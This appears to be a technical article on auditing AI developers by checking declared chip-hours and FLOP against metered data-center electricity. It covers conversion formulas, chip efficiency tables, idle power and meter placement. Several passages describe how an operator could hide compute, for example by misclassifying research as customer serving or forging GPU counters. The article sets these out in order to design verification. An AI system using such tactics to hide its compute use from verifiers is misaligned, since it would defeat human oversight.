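# Checking declared AI compute use against data-center electricity consumption

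## Declared chip-hours, metered energy and how they are compared

Checking declared AI compute use against electricity consumption is a proposed way of auditing AI developers. A developer declares how much computing it did in a given period and for what purposes, and an outside party compares the declaration with the electricity that the data centers drew in that period. Because all computing uses electricity and someone other than the developer can own the meter on the supply line, the comparison rests partly on evidence that the developer does not produce. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurately kilowatt-hours can be converted to hours of chip use and, in some versions, then to numbers of arithmetic operations, since each conversion adds error.

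### Chips, hours and kilowatt-hours

AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), from Nvidia and others, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their use is commonly measured in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so a thousand accelerators in use for a full day make 24,000 chip-hours. Cloud companies bill in this unit. It is a coarse measure because an accelerator that spends half the hour waiting for data counts the same as one that calculates without pause.

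The finer unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Every accelerator has a peak rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a workload's utilization is the share of that peak it achieves. A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. A device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules.

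Accelerators do two broad kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running the model over large amounts of data. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs. These outputs may be for customers or for the developer itself, for instance when coding agents write and launch experiments. The same chips can often do any of this work.

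The operator runs the data center and makes the declaration. The verifier checks the declaration and could be a hired auditor, a regulator or, under a treaty, another state.

### Why a developer might have to declare its compute

AI systems now do some AI research, and several proposals would have developers report how much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for this. The twelfth is how compute, measured in FLOP, is divided among seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. The first three are successive stages in making a model, from the long initial run on general data to the later refinement of its behavior. Evaluation tests the model, and experimentation covers the trial runs researchers use to compare ideas. Internal inference is the company's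 own use of its models, for example as coding and research agents, and external deployment is serving customers. If internal inference takes a larger share of compute, AI is probably doing more of the research. The comparison with external deployment matters because a company that is simply growing will use more of both.

Proposals to limit such research need the same figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every workload with its user, chip type, time window and GPU-hours, sort the log into categories, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the shares. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to customers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The idle category covers both spare machines kept running and new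 racks that nobody has started to use, which can draw quite different amounts of electricity. The scheme also converts different chips into equivalents of a reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100, before adding them up. Checking the log against metered electricity would require the figures from before that conversion, because two chips that count the same in H100-equivalents may draw different amounts of power.

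Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every scheme for slowing AI development depends on such declarations, including schemes that never mention compute. A developer could evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. For example, a rule that delays the internal use of a new model works only to the extent that the verifier knows what all the chips were doing.

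No rule in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a breakdown of this kind. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists compute use by task among the kinds of information for which federal and state disclosure requirements are minimal. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. In 2024 the federal government proposed a standing duty to report on frontier AI development but never finalized the rule. The pending FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would add confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish the compute breakdown voluntarily and advise against a legal mandate. Dean and Larsen partly disagree, and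 want the figures reported as soon as possible in a channel where misreporting carries real liability, such as financial disclosures.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes what the EU's AI Act requires developers to record and report about training. A developer must notify the Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. For every general-purpose model, it must also document the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give the relevant information to the authorities on request. These figures cover individual models, so they do not show how a developer divided its whole stock of chips among research, training and customers.

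The compute figures published so far are either voluntary disclosures or in units other than chip-hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from within the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the snapshot covered one week in July, and research driven by AI made up about 12% of the company's AI research compute. The company's stock-market filing breaks down its compute spending in dollars. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts that spending at $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third going to serve customers by the filing's estimate. Dollar figures are hard to convert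 into chip-hours, and harder still to convert into kilowatt-hours, because the price of a chip-hour varies with the chip and the contract.

The company supplies all these numbers. Chan and colleagues rate compute figures as highly sensitive because they reveal a developer's resources and research productivity to competitors, and they warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Erben and colleagues see a similar weakness in the European documents. They suggest that a regulator compare a declared training total with a second estimate, based on hardware hours inferred from energy consumption. But an operator that also supplies the energy figure could falsify the data so that the two estimates agree.

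### Compute accounting

Checking declared AI compute use against electricity consumption is a form of compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines compute accounting as verifying how much AI compute an operator used, and verifying that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. If they account for nearly all of it, too little remains for large-scale undeclared work. Earlier writers used the term only for estimating how much compute a customer consumed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same procedure from the data center's side. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the registry, and then shows that not enough chip-hours are left over for a violation.

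Detecting a smaller violation requires a more complete account of the metered energy. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips for several months. In a data center with 100,000 accelerators, 5,000 of them are 5% of the total, so an account that explains the metered energy only to within 10% could miss a project of that size.

The main difficulty is that no simple measurement gives an accelerator's rate of computation. Utilization runs from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. The rate also depends on which operations are counted. The distinct operations a training run needs are its model FLOP, but the hardware often executes more. When the chip works backward through the network to compute corrections, it needs intermediate results a second time, and recalculating them can be faster than fetching them from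 memory. These repeated calculations count as hardware FLOP but not as model FLOP, so hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes them and model FLOP utilization (MFU) does not. If a training step needs three units of arithmetic and the chip repeats one of them, HFU is four-thirds of MFU.

Baker and colleagues give three ways to do the accounting. All three assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared workloads by other means, such as re-running parts of them on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

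Option A counts active chip-hours and assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier credits the operator with

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared model FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

and sets the peak and the MFU on the high side, so that the credit comes out small. Take an accelerator with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, and a declared training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ model FLOP. At an assumed MFU of 50% the run explains 2 million chip-hours. If the operator's engineers reached only 40%, the run really took 2.5 million, and an honest operator has half a million chip-hours that it cannot explain. The opposite error is worse for the verifier. If it assumes 40% and the operator achieves 50%, the operator receives half a million chip-hours of free cover. Baker and colleagues would therefore use the best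 MFU attainable in practice, estimated from similar workloads and from theoretical models, and would offer technical help to operators who fall short of it. They concede that significant error bars may remain.

Option B moves the comparison from hours to operations. The verifier estimates the hardware FLOP from physical measurements, chiefly by multiplying power at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per joule and adding up over time:

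$$\text{total hardware FLOP} = \int P(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt$$

Here P is power in watts and η is operations per joule, which changes with the workload, the clock speed, the temperature and the type of arithmetic. The verifier compares this total with the declared model FLOP multiplied by an allowed ratio of HFU to MFU. A ratio of 1 is the strictest and permits no repeated calculation. Suppose the chips in the example above repeated a third as much arithmetic as the model needed, so that the measured total is 4.8 × 10²⁴ hardware FLOP. With a ratio of 1, a quarter of the total is unexplained although the operator hid nothing. A ratio of four-thirds explains the whole total, but an operator that avoids the repetition can use the difference for something else. The rules could cap the ratio, but this would make training substantially less efficient. The problem mostly disappears for inference, because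 HFU equals MFU by default.

A power reading may also fit several kinds of work, each with a different number of operations. Baker and colleagues use simplified numbers to show how an operator could exploit this. One server could have done 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares the 100-FLOP option for each server but runs the 200-FLOP option on both, completing the declared work and hiding an equal amount. A verifier could reject such wasteful combinations, which would not disadvantage an honest operator, since it had no reason to choose them.

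For training, a verifier cannot combine the strictest assumptions of A and B. Repeating calculations is often the efficient choice, so an operator that runs at the highest possible MFU will usually have an HFU higher than its MFU.

Option C checks for the physical signature that each declared workload should produce over time on given hardware, such as a characteristic rise and fall in power or data traffic. The verifier counts the chip-hours that show an expected signature and treats the rest as unexplained. It can learn the signature by running the workload on similar machines of its own, or the operator may be able to derive it from a model of the workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this type of check to the current that flows into a GPU. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might fit a declared workload into fewer chip-hours while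 preserving its signature, then use the hours it saved. They also see C as a complement to A, since a new algorithm that raises MFU above the assumed value might produce an unfamiliar signature.

### From chip-hours to a meter reading

All three options use electricity measurements, but chip-hours need the least detailed ones. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest meters on the power distribution units that feed each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras, though they think many methods would work for such a coarse quantity. A few standard meters can measure a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely may require altering servers to fit thousands of sensors between chips and their power supplies. Metering the whole data center is cheaper but less accurate, because the total includes processors, network links and cooling, whose consumption the verifier has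 to estimate and subtract.

For a meter on the whole facility, the relation between the reading and the chips is

$$\text{facility energy} = \text{PUE} \times (\text{active chip-hours} \times \text{active power} + \text{idle chip-hours} \times \text{idle power} + \text{other equipment})$$

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is total facility energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and the rest of the building add 20% to the computing equipment's energy. Active power is an accelerator's average draw while it does declared work, and idle power is its draw when it is switched on but doing no declared work. Other equipment is the energy used by everything else in the racks, including ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches. Powers are in kilowatts and energies in kilowatt-hours. The line between an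 accelerator and other equipment can be drawn in different places, as long as no energy is counted twice. If active power already includes a share of the server's fans, the other equipment term must exclude the fans.

Reconciliation compares the energy that a declaration implies with the metered energy. In an example with invented round numbers, a facility with 1,000 accelerators declares 20,000 active and 4,000 idle chip-hours for one day. Active chips draw 1 kW, idle chips draw 0.2 kW, the other equipment uses 5,200 kWh, and the PUE is 1.2. The declaration implies 1.2 × (20,000 + 800 + 5,200), or 31,200 kWh.

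The verifier can also work backward. If it knows how many accelerators are switched on, it knows the sum of active and idle chip-hours, and the identity gives

$$\text{active chip-hours} = \frac{\text{facility energy}/\text{PUE} - \text{other equipment} - \text{all chip-hours} \times \text{idle power}}{\text{active power} - \text{idle power}}$$

With the same figures, this gives 20,000. The denominator is the difference between a chip's working and idle power, here 0.8 kW, because the expected total already includes its idle draw. The higher the idle draw, the less an extra hour of work adds to the metered energy.

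### What a high, low or matching reading implies

Suppose the meter shows 35,040 kWh, or 3,840 more than the declaration implies. Undeclared work would explain the excess, since the meter would show exactly this total if all 4,000 chip-hours declared idle had been active. The excess could also arise if the declared work drew 1.16 kW per chip instead of the 1 kW the verifier assumed, or if the PUE was about 1.35 on a hot day. A high reading therefore suggests undeclared computation and gives the verifier reason to ask which of the assumed values was wrong. The credibility of the operator's answer depends on how tightly other measurements constrain those values.

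A reading that is too low can be a sign of a different lie, in which the operator overstates its compute. If an operator may use only a limited share of its compute for research, it can lower the declared share by overstating its other work. Suppose it ran 6,000 chip-hours of research and 9,000 of customer serving, a research share of 40%, but declared 14,000 hours of serving, for a share of 30%. The declared total is again 20,000 active chip-hours, but only 15,000 took place, and the meter shows 26,400 kWh where the declaration implies 31,200. The operator might explain the gap by saying that its chips ran at only 0.8 kW. But a given workload on a given chip needs some minimum amount of energy, so a reading below the minimum for the declared work refutes the declaration, provided that the meter covers every source of supply, including on-site generators.

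When the two figures match, the verifier knows only that the declaration is consistent with the metered electricity. The chips may have done entirely different work during their 20,000 hours. Errors can also offset one another, as when an operator overstates the power its declared work needs and uses the difference for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power draw limits hidden computing "only weakly on its own". Baker and colleagues address part of this problem without relying on the meter, by having the verifier re-run samples of the declared workloads.

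The energy comparison can miss chip-hours declared under the wrong use. If the operator in the first example did 8,000 chip-hours of research and declared them as customer serving, the active chip-hours would stay at 20,000 and, as long as the two uses draw similar power, the expected energy would stay at 31,200 kWh. The risk is greatest between research inference and customer serving, which can run the same model on the same chips. Dean and Larsen count the misclassification of research that advances capabilities among the attacks that worry them most. They propose that the log record, for each inference job, the key of the account that requested it and whether its output feeds into training. They also propose that each published disclosure describe a random sample of the projects that the developer classed as harmless.

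## Converting watts into operations

To compare metered energy with declared chip-hours, a verifier needs to know how much power a working chip draws. To compare it with declared FLOP, the verifier also needs to know how many operations the chip performs per joule. That number is much harder to determine because it depends on the software as well as the chip.

### From a datasheet to FLOP per kilowatt-hour

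A first estimate needs only the chip's peak rate and its rated power, both from the datasheet. The rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the draw for which the manufacturer tells buyers to plan their power supply and cooling. Dividing the peak rate by the rated power gives operations per joule, and utilization scales the result down:

$$\text{FLOP per joule} = \frac{\text{peak FLOP/s}}{\text{rated power in watts}} \times \text{utilization}$$

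Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, list Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion dense 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and 700 W. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Datasheets often print a "sparse" rate twice as high, which applies only if half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Dividing the H100's dense rate by its power gives 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The chip could therefore perform at most 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with one kilowatt-hour. At 40% utilization and full rated power, it would perform 2.0 × 10¹⁸. These figures cover only the energy used by the chip.

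Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has a dense 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. The datasheet's specification tables give no power rating for the chip, but its performance projections for one Rubin system assume 1,800 W per GPU. At that power and 40% utilization, Rubin performs 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a vendor's product page, gives a rating of 2,300 W, which would lower the result to 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

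AMD's specifications for the MI455X, launched in July 2026, list a 16-bit peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but no power rating, so this calculation uses the previous model, the MI355X. AMD's datasheet lists a maximum power of 1,400 W for the MI355X, and HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X*, a hardware database entry, gives a dense 16-bit peak of 2.52 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, this works out to 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour.

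The same arithmetic for six chips, with utilization held at 40% throughout, gives these factors:

| Chip | Number format | Peak rate (10¹² FLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | FLOP per joule at peak (10¹²) | FLOP per kWh at 40% (10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 700 | 2.83 | 4.1 |
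| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 16-bit | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1.79 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3.57 | 5.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 1,400 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| AMD MI355X | 16-bit | 2,520 | 1,400 | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| AMD MI355X | 8-bit | 5,030 | 1,400 | 3.59 | 5.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 4-bit | 10,070 | 1,400 | 7.19 | 10.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2.22 | 3.2 |
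| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 1,800 | 9.72 | 14.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 1,800 | 19.4 | 28.0 |

The A100 and B200 figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The B300 rates are Nvidia's totals for a 72-chip rack, divided by 72 and halved where they appear to assume sparsity.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the number of operations per joule grew less than threefold from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin. It fell between the B200 and this version of the B300, because Nvidia raised the power limit by 40% but the 16-bit rate by only about a tenth. The number format matters more than the chip generation. A Rubin chip performs almost nine times as many operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers and that inference is more likely to use an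 integer format such as 4-bit. A declaration in FLOP is therefore hard to check against energy use unless it also gives the format.

Published rates can mislead too. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists the MI355X at 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit, which matches the sparse rate in HMC Tech's entry. The article also describes the MI455X as up to four times faster in that format, which fits only the MI355X's lower, dense rate. A verifier that copied the sparse rate by mistake would double its estimate.

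A higher peak rate also doesn't guarantee more work. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) generated text with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. The 8-bit version was about 35% faster than one 16-bit format and no faster than the other, although 8-bit arithmetic typically has at least twice the peak rate. Utilization must have fallen by roughly half when the format changed, so the constant 40% utilization in the table is only a simplification.

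### Measured power and rated power

The worked figures also assume that a chip draws its full rated power. If it draws only a share *p* of it, then

$$\text{FLOP per joule} = \frac{\text{peak FLOP/s}}{\text{rated power in watts}} \times \frac{\text{utilization}}{p}$$

An H100 at 40% utilization performs 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour if it draws 80% of its rated power, and 2.0 × 10¹⁸ if it draws its full rated power. If power were exactly proportional to utilization, the ratio of utilization to power would be constant, and FLOP could be calculated directly from the meter reading.

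Working servers usually draw less than their rated power. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, but its median draw was 7.92 kW while it trained a 13-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about images. A stress test that pushed the GPUs, CPUs and memory to their limits reached 8.48 kW.

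This gap would matter even in a check of chip-hours. A verifier that assumed 10.2 kW for every eight chips would expect 1,275 kWh per thousand declared chip-hours, but the language-model job used about 990. The operator could therefore run 29% more chip-hours than it declared before its electricity use exceeded what the verifier expected.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, combined the Brookhaven readings with data from a public benchmark, for nine workloads on between one and 64 such servers. No workload averaged more than 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating. Estimates of each job's energy from the server's rated power were off by 37% on average, and estimates from the GPUs' ratings alone by 27%. A fitted formula reduced the error to about 11%, and to 5.4% on four workloads that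 had played no part in the fitting. For language models the formula is

$$\text{average server power} = 1.86\ \text{kW} + 6.89\ \text{kW} \times \frac{\log x}{5.11 + \log x}$$

where *x* is the arithmetic per server in one training step. Multiplied by a job's duration, it predicts energy well. It cannot easily run in reverse, from energy to FLOP, since a thousandfold increase in *x*, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, raises the predicted power by only about 3%.

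Power draw varies more for single chips than for whole servers. Zand and colleagues ran image-recognition models on B200s and B300s and recorded power from the sensor on the chip's board. Depending on the model being run, the B200 drew between 58% and 97% of its 1,000 W rating and the B300 between 36% and 95% of 1,100 W. These were single runs, with readings from one GPU out of eight. The B300's rating was lower than the 1,400 W in the table because Nvidia sells the chip with different power limits for different systems, so a verifier would have to know which version it was metering.

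The LLM-PowerTrace dataset covers many more conditions. Wang and colleagues recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which adapt an existing model to new data, and 405 serving runs, on up to four types of Nvidia GPU. As they increased the size of the model, the batch or the prompt, power climbed and then leveled off near the chip's power limit. Beyond that point, extra work lengthened the job but barely changed the power.

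They also fitted an equation that predicts power during serving from the chip, the model, the number of simultaneous requests and several other settings. Its median error was 2.7% on the 253 runs used for fitting. For a larger model from another family, its predictions were about 10% too high. A verifier that knows these details of the declared workload can therefore calculate the expected power fairly closely. However, the power readings come from the GPUs' own sensors, which on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the running time.

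### Why power does not track utilization

Image-recognition training runs by Latif and colleagues show that power and useful work are only loosely connected. They trained the same network for 200 passes over the same images, first in batches of 512 images and then in batches of 4,096. Both runs required practically the same arithmetic, but the small batches consumed 123 kWh and the large ones 30 kWh. The server drew less power with small batches (4.68 kW against 6.26 kW) but took almost 27 hours instead of about five. Newkirk and colleagues attribute the slowness to frequent memory transfers, during which the arithmetic units wait for data. The large-batch run therefore performed about four times as many operations per kilowatt-hour on the same chips.

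Memory can limit text generation in the same way. For each new token, a word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it processes many requests together, it reads the parameters once for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that processing 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of 17 to 72. The arithmetic per token is roughly the same, so FLOP per joule must have risen by a similar factor. Power changed far less. For an H200 serving an 8-billion-parameter model, their equation gives about 490 W with one request and roughly the chip's 700 W limit with 256.

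Chips also waste energy when they sit idle between short programs. On one of Zand and colleagues' image models, the B300 processed 2.9 images per joule and the B200 processed 8.8, although the two chips have similar 16-bit peak rates. The model runs as many short programs in sequence, and the B300 spent much of its time idle between them. The cause could be slow program launches or immature software for a new chip, and the measurements cannot distinguish the two. If the cause is immature software, an update could change the FLOP per joule by a large factor, even with the same chip and declared workload.

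When many chips train one model, they also wait for each other's results and draw less power while waiting. In the benchmark data that Newkirk and colleagues used, one server used 3.39 kWh to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model to a set quality. Eight servers used 5.43 kWh for the same task, and 64 servers used 12.10 kWh. Waiting probably accounts for only part of the increase, because the larger groups also powered a network. The 64-server run also used bigger batches and lasted only about two minutes, so start-up made up a larger share of the run.

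The operator can also deliberately change the conversion by lowering a chip's clock speed. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, which reduces the energy of each operation. In Wang and colleagues' tests on an H100, energy per token was lowest at 1,200 MHz, 39% below the chip's top setting of 1,980 MHz. By their equation, this reduction in clock speed cuts the power above idle by about half. The estimate is based on tests of three models on one machine.

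An operator can also set a power cap in software, which makes the chip slow its clock to stay below the limit. Some of the H100 machines that Wang and colleagues rented were capped at 525 to 599 W instead of the usual 700 W. A verifier that expects 700 W may think a capped chip is partly idle, even though the chip is running continuously and doing more arithmetic per joule than usual.

### How high utilization is in practice

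Baker and colleagues' range for utilization, from below 1% to around 90%, is too wide to use in a conversion, so the verifier needs figures for particular kinds of work. For serving, utilization can be roughly calculated from Zand and colleagues' throughput figures. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters. One B200 generated about 4,100 tokens per second with a model of that size, which is 26% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Eight B200s generated about 11,000, or 9% of their combined peak. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the eight chips reached only about 2%. The calculation may leave out the work of reading the prompts, and the test used just 150 of them, so a busy commercial service could reach considerably higher utilization.

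LLM-PowerTrace reports measurements of training on a small setup. On H200s, which have the same 16-bit peak and power limit as the H100, the energy of a fine-tuning step rose almost linearly with the calculated number of operations, at about 4.5 joules per 10¹² FLOP plus a fixed amount per step, compared with a datasheet minimum of 0.7 joules per 10¹² FLOP. Even without the fixed amount, a kilowatt-hour yielded only 0.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half the figure in the H100 example, and utilization cannot have been above about 16%. This low value is partly due to the fine-tuning method, which stores the model in 4-bit form and has to unpack the numbers before using them. Unpacking takes energy but does not count as model arithmetic.

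Large training runs use much better-optimized software, so 16% would be a poor guide to them. Latif and colleagues observe that companies now release less about their hardware and metered energy, partly because such details can be a competitive advantage. The 40% in the H100 example is an assumption that a verifier would have to replace with a measurement for each run.

### Estimating FLOP on a Jetson board

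The straight line in the fine-tuning data suggests that energy can give a good FLOP estimate once someone has calibrated the conversion for a particular chip and type of work. A small demonstration tried this on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board Nvidia computer that draws at most 25 W. The estimator reads the board's power sensor and the activity of its memory controller, and calculates

$$\text{FLOP} = \frac{E - e_{\text{mem}}D - P_{\text{o}}t}{e_{\text{op}}}$$

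Here *E* is the energy used above the idle level, *D* is the amount of data moved between memory and GPU, and *t* is the duration of the job. The calibration supplies *e*<sub>mem</sub>, the energy to move a unit of data; *P*<sub>o</sub>, a fixed overhead power during any job; and *e*<sub>op</sub>, the energy per operation. The subtractions are necessary because the sensor cannot measure the GPU separately from the ordinary processor.

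The test consisted of 26 miniature training runs on random data, with the true FLOP calculated from the sizes of the matrices. The analysis used only the 21 runs in which the GPU was active at least 80% of the time. In each of 200 random splits, the estimator was calibrated on 14 of these runs and used to predict the FLOP of the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, with almost no bias toward high or low estimates. In 59% of the splits, though, at least one of the seven predictions was off by more than 10%.

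These are good results for a cooperative operator. All the runs used 32-bit numbers on one board with no network, and none was designed to deceive the estimator. The 80% filter also removed poorly utilized jobs, whose power draw is the hardest to convert into operations. Activity is a lenient standard, because a GPU counts as active whenever it is running something, however slowly. Latif and colleagues' "GPU utilization" of 36% for the small batches probably measures activity in this sense, so the share of peak FLOP/s may have been far lower.

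### Why chip-hours are easier to check

A verifier using the Jetson method in a data center would need trustworthy readings of memory activity. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. They propose sending the GPU timed puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and inferring from slow answers that other work is occupying it. They offer this as a rough indicator and do not claim it would withstand a determined cheat.

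Chip-hours avoid most of these difficulties. The verifier can count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period to get an upper limit without a power reading. To estimate how many of those hours were active, it needs the typical power of a busy chip. Across Newkirk and colleagues' nine workloads, average server power ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW, a factor of 1.7. FLOP per joule differed by a factor of four between just two of those workloads, the image-recognition runs with small and large batches.

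Chip-hours don't capture utilization, so an operator that doubles its utilization gets twice as much research from the same chip-hours. If its chips were already near their power limit, its metered electricity use may barely change. If the operator declares FLOP instead, as in Baker and colleagues' Option A, the verifier must still account for utilization when converting them to chip-hours.

Energy use is harder to convert into chip-hours or FLOP when a site has more than one type of chip. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s, and a meter shows that the chips used 20,400 kWh in a day, half of what they would use at full rated power. Ignoring idle draw, the B200s alone could have used this energy in 20,400 chip-hours, performing 6.6 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilization. Or the H100s could have run all day and the B200s could have used the remaining energy in 3,600 chip-hours. At the same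 utilization, that would be more chip-hours (27,600) but less computation (4.6 × 10²² FLOP). The verifier cannot tell from the total energy which of these happened.

Operations per watt depend on the chip and the number format. In Dean and Larsen's proposed H100-equivalents, a Rubin chip would count as about four H100s by its 16-bit peak rate and almost nine by its 8-bit rate, but its assumed power of 1,800 W is only 2.6 times the H100's. Outside researchers often have to guess which chips a site contains. Epoch AI infers them from the owner's recent purchases, and for a Google data center that opened in early 2026 it would assume a mix of two TPU generations. A verifier with site access could inspect the racks and meter each type of chip separately. This would remove the ambiguity when estimating chip-hours, but to estimate FLOP the verifier would still need each workload's number format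 and utilization.

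## Idle chips, cooling and the position of the meter

Electricity passes through several pieces of equipment between the grid and an accelerator, and each consumes or loses part of it. The position of a verifier's meter determines how much of this consumption and loss the verifier has to estimate.

### From the grid connection to the chip

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how power is distributed at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Transformers first lower the grid voltage, losing some energy as heat whenever they are on and more as the current rises. The power then reaches 60 main switchboards of up to about 3 MW each, which feed both the computing equipment and the cooling. Smaller switchboards divide the power among panels limited to 197.5 kW each, enough for about four GPU racks.

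Many data centers also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that supplies power in an outage until backup generators start. Common designs convert the incoming alternating current to direct current and back, losing some energy in each conversion.

Inside the rack, power supplies lose about 4% of the power in the final conversion to direct current. Meta plans for a peak input of 56.0 kW to a rack of 36 GPUs. The GPUs and their memory account for 34.6 kW of this, or 62%. The switches that link the GPUs take 9.4 kW and the CPUs take 3.6 kW. The rest goes mainly to network cards, optical links, fans and losses in voltage regulators. Outside the GPU racks, the network that joins them uses another 8 to 9% of the site's power.

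The number of meters rises steeply toward the chip. The figures for panels and racks below are estimates that cover only the GPU racks.

| Position of the meter | Meters at Meta's site | What the reading includes | What the verifier still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One or a few | Everything the site takes from the grid | Transformer and UPS losses, cooling, network, storage, other server parts |
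| Main switchboard | 60 | Computing equipment and cooling in one part of a building | Cooling, network, storage, other server parts |
| Panel | About 600 | A few racks, including any cooling racks among them | Cooling racks, other server parts |
| Rack input | About 2,300 | One rack and the losses in its power supplies | Processors, switches, fans, conversion losses |
| Chip supply | 83,000 | One chip | None of the chip's energy, but still the kind of work |

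Metering each rack requires more meters and can also miss racks that the operator failed to declare. A grid meter covers every rack that runs on grid power, whether declared or not. A verifier could install both kinds and check that the rack readings, plus plausible losses, add up to the grid reading.

### What idle chips draw

Even a perfect reading at the chip would include energy drawn while the chip was idle. An idle GPU's power draw depends on whether a program is loaded. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured four types of GPU, first with no program and then with a program that had claimed the GPU but gave it nothing to do.

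| Chip | No program (W) | Program loaded, no work (W) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (300 W version) | 54 | 80 | 300 |
| Nvidia L40S | 36 | 103 | 350 |
| Nvidia H100 | 72 | 122 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 182 | 234 | 1,000 |

The second figure is higher because a loaded program makes the GPU hold its clock at top speed, ready to respond. On the H100, the clock rises from 345 to 1,980 MHz. The size of the loaded model makes almost no difference. Filling as much as 72 GB of memory changed the power draw by less than 1 W, since memory chips refresh all their cells whether or not they hold data.

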